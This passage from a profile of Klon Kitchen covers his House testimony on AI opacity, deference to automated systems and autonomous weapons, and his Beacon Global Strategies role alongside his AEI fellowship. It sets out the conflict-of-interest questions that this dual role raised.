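- Some systems will give correct answers without anyone being able to explain how they reached them, which makes bias hard to find and decisions hard to justify.
- As systems prove accurate, people will tend to defer to them, even though they can fail in situations unlike their training, so institutions must decide when human judgment should prevail.
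- Weapons may choose and attack targets without direct human control.

The first three make the fourth harder. An officer who can't follow a system's reasoning, and has often seen it be right, has little basis for overruling it when it picks a target. Kitchen wanted autonomous weapons to comply with the laws of war, including distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (avoiding civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain). He also warned against losing human control over life-and-death decisions, but he didn't say whether a person should have to approve each attack. Mahmoudian was clearer at the hearing, saying that humans should make lethal decisions with AI informing them.

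Kitchen said that safeguards mattered, but that the country should not have to finish them before going ahead with AI. He urged Congress to treat AI's problems as "challenges that have to be managed, not solved", since waiting for an ideal solution would waste the American opportunity. This approach is reasonable for logistics software, where officials can correct mistakes as they go, but harder to accept for autonomous weapons, where an early mistake can kill people.

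### Two affiliations

*Man and Machine* (2024), the House Armed Services Committee's official hearing transcript, lists Kitchen as a nonresident senior fellow at AEI. His written statement gives his title as "Senior Fellow" and includes AEI's standard notice that the views are the author's own. He did not mention Beacon in the statement or during the hearing, which was about technology policy, although he was by then representing technology companies.

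Kitchen had explained the problem in *Farewell (But Not Goodbye)*, the last issue of his newsletter, The Current. He wrote that his new job required him to advocate for his clients as effectively as possible, and that however many disclaimers he added, he "would never be able to credibly claim independence". He gave up the newsletter for this reason, but said he would stay at AEI to do academic research and continue to write opinion articles.

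He didn't say why the conflict ruled out a newsletter but not a think tank post. One possible reason is that The Dispatch sells journalism, and readers expect journalists not to have clients, while nonresident fellows often have other jobs. But members of Congress also have reason to want to know about a witness's clients, especially when the witness testifies as a scholar.

The committee may well have known about Beacon. The firm had publicly announced his hiring, and Gallagher introduced him as someone many on Capitol Hill turned to for advice. House witnesses also file a *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, on which they state whether they represent themselves or an organisation. Kitchen's form would be the best evidence of what he told the committee. His biographies at Aspen Digital and the Federalist Society list both affiliations, so he has not generally hidden the Beacon job.

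The overlap matters most for his criticism of the EU, because American technology companies stood to gain if Washington resisted European regulation. It matters less for TikTok, which he had attacked since 2019. His call for tighter controls on chips went against the interests of companies that sell to China. None of this suggests that a client shaped his testimony, but the public cannot tell which of his recommendations would have helped or hurt his clients without knowing who they were.

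### Writing and posts since 2024

Kitchen appears to have resumed The Kitchen Sync by April 2024. An earlier version of the National Security Institute's list of his work attributes his 1 April article on AI's energy demand to the newsletter, while a later version attributes it to AEI. AEI was probably republishing the newsletter, since most of his AEI pieces that spring came out on Mondays, the day the newsletter used to appear. If so, he had returned to the kind of writing he gave up in 2023 because he could not claim independence. His subjects included Microsoft's security reforms, AI infrastructure and the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. All three could matter to clients of a technology policy practice.

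The newest item on the institute's list is dated 6 July 2024. Its title, "The US Must Secure Its Supremacy Against China in AI and Cloud Computing", takes up two themes of his House testimony. There is little public record of his views after that, including on the chip controls and AI policies of 2025 and 2026, though he may have continued to write or speak elsewhere.

Divyansh Kaushik, a specialist in AI and US-China competition, joined Kitchen's practice at Beacon in June 2024 (Beacon Global Strategies, 2024). The firm added Michael Sobolik and Natalia Cote-Muñoz to the technology team in October 2026. In January 2026 it had set up a separate practice for export controls and industrial strategy, which covers AI and semiconductors and is led by Meghan Harris (Beacon Global Strategies, 2026). At least some of the firm's work on chip controls is therefore now outside Kitchen's practice.

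In late 2026, Kitchen's Beacon profile still listed him as a managing director and head of the Global Technology Policy Practice. It also listed him as a nonresident senior fellow at AEI.
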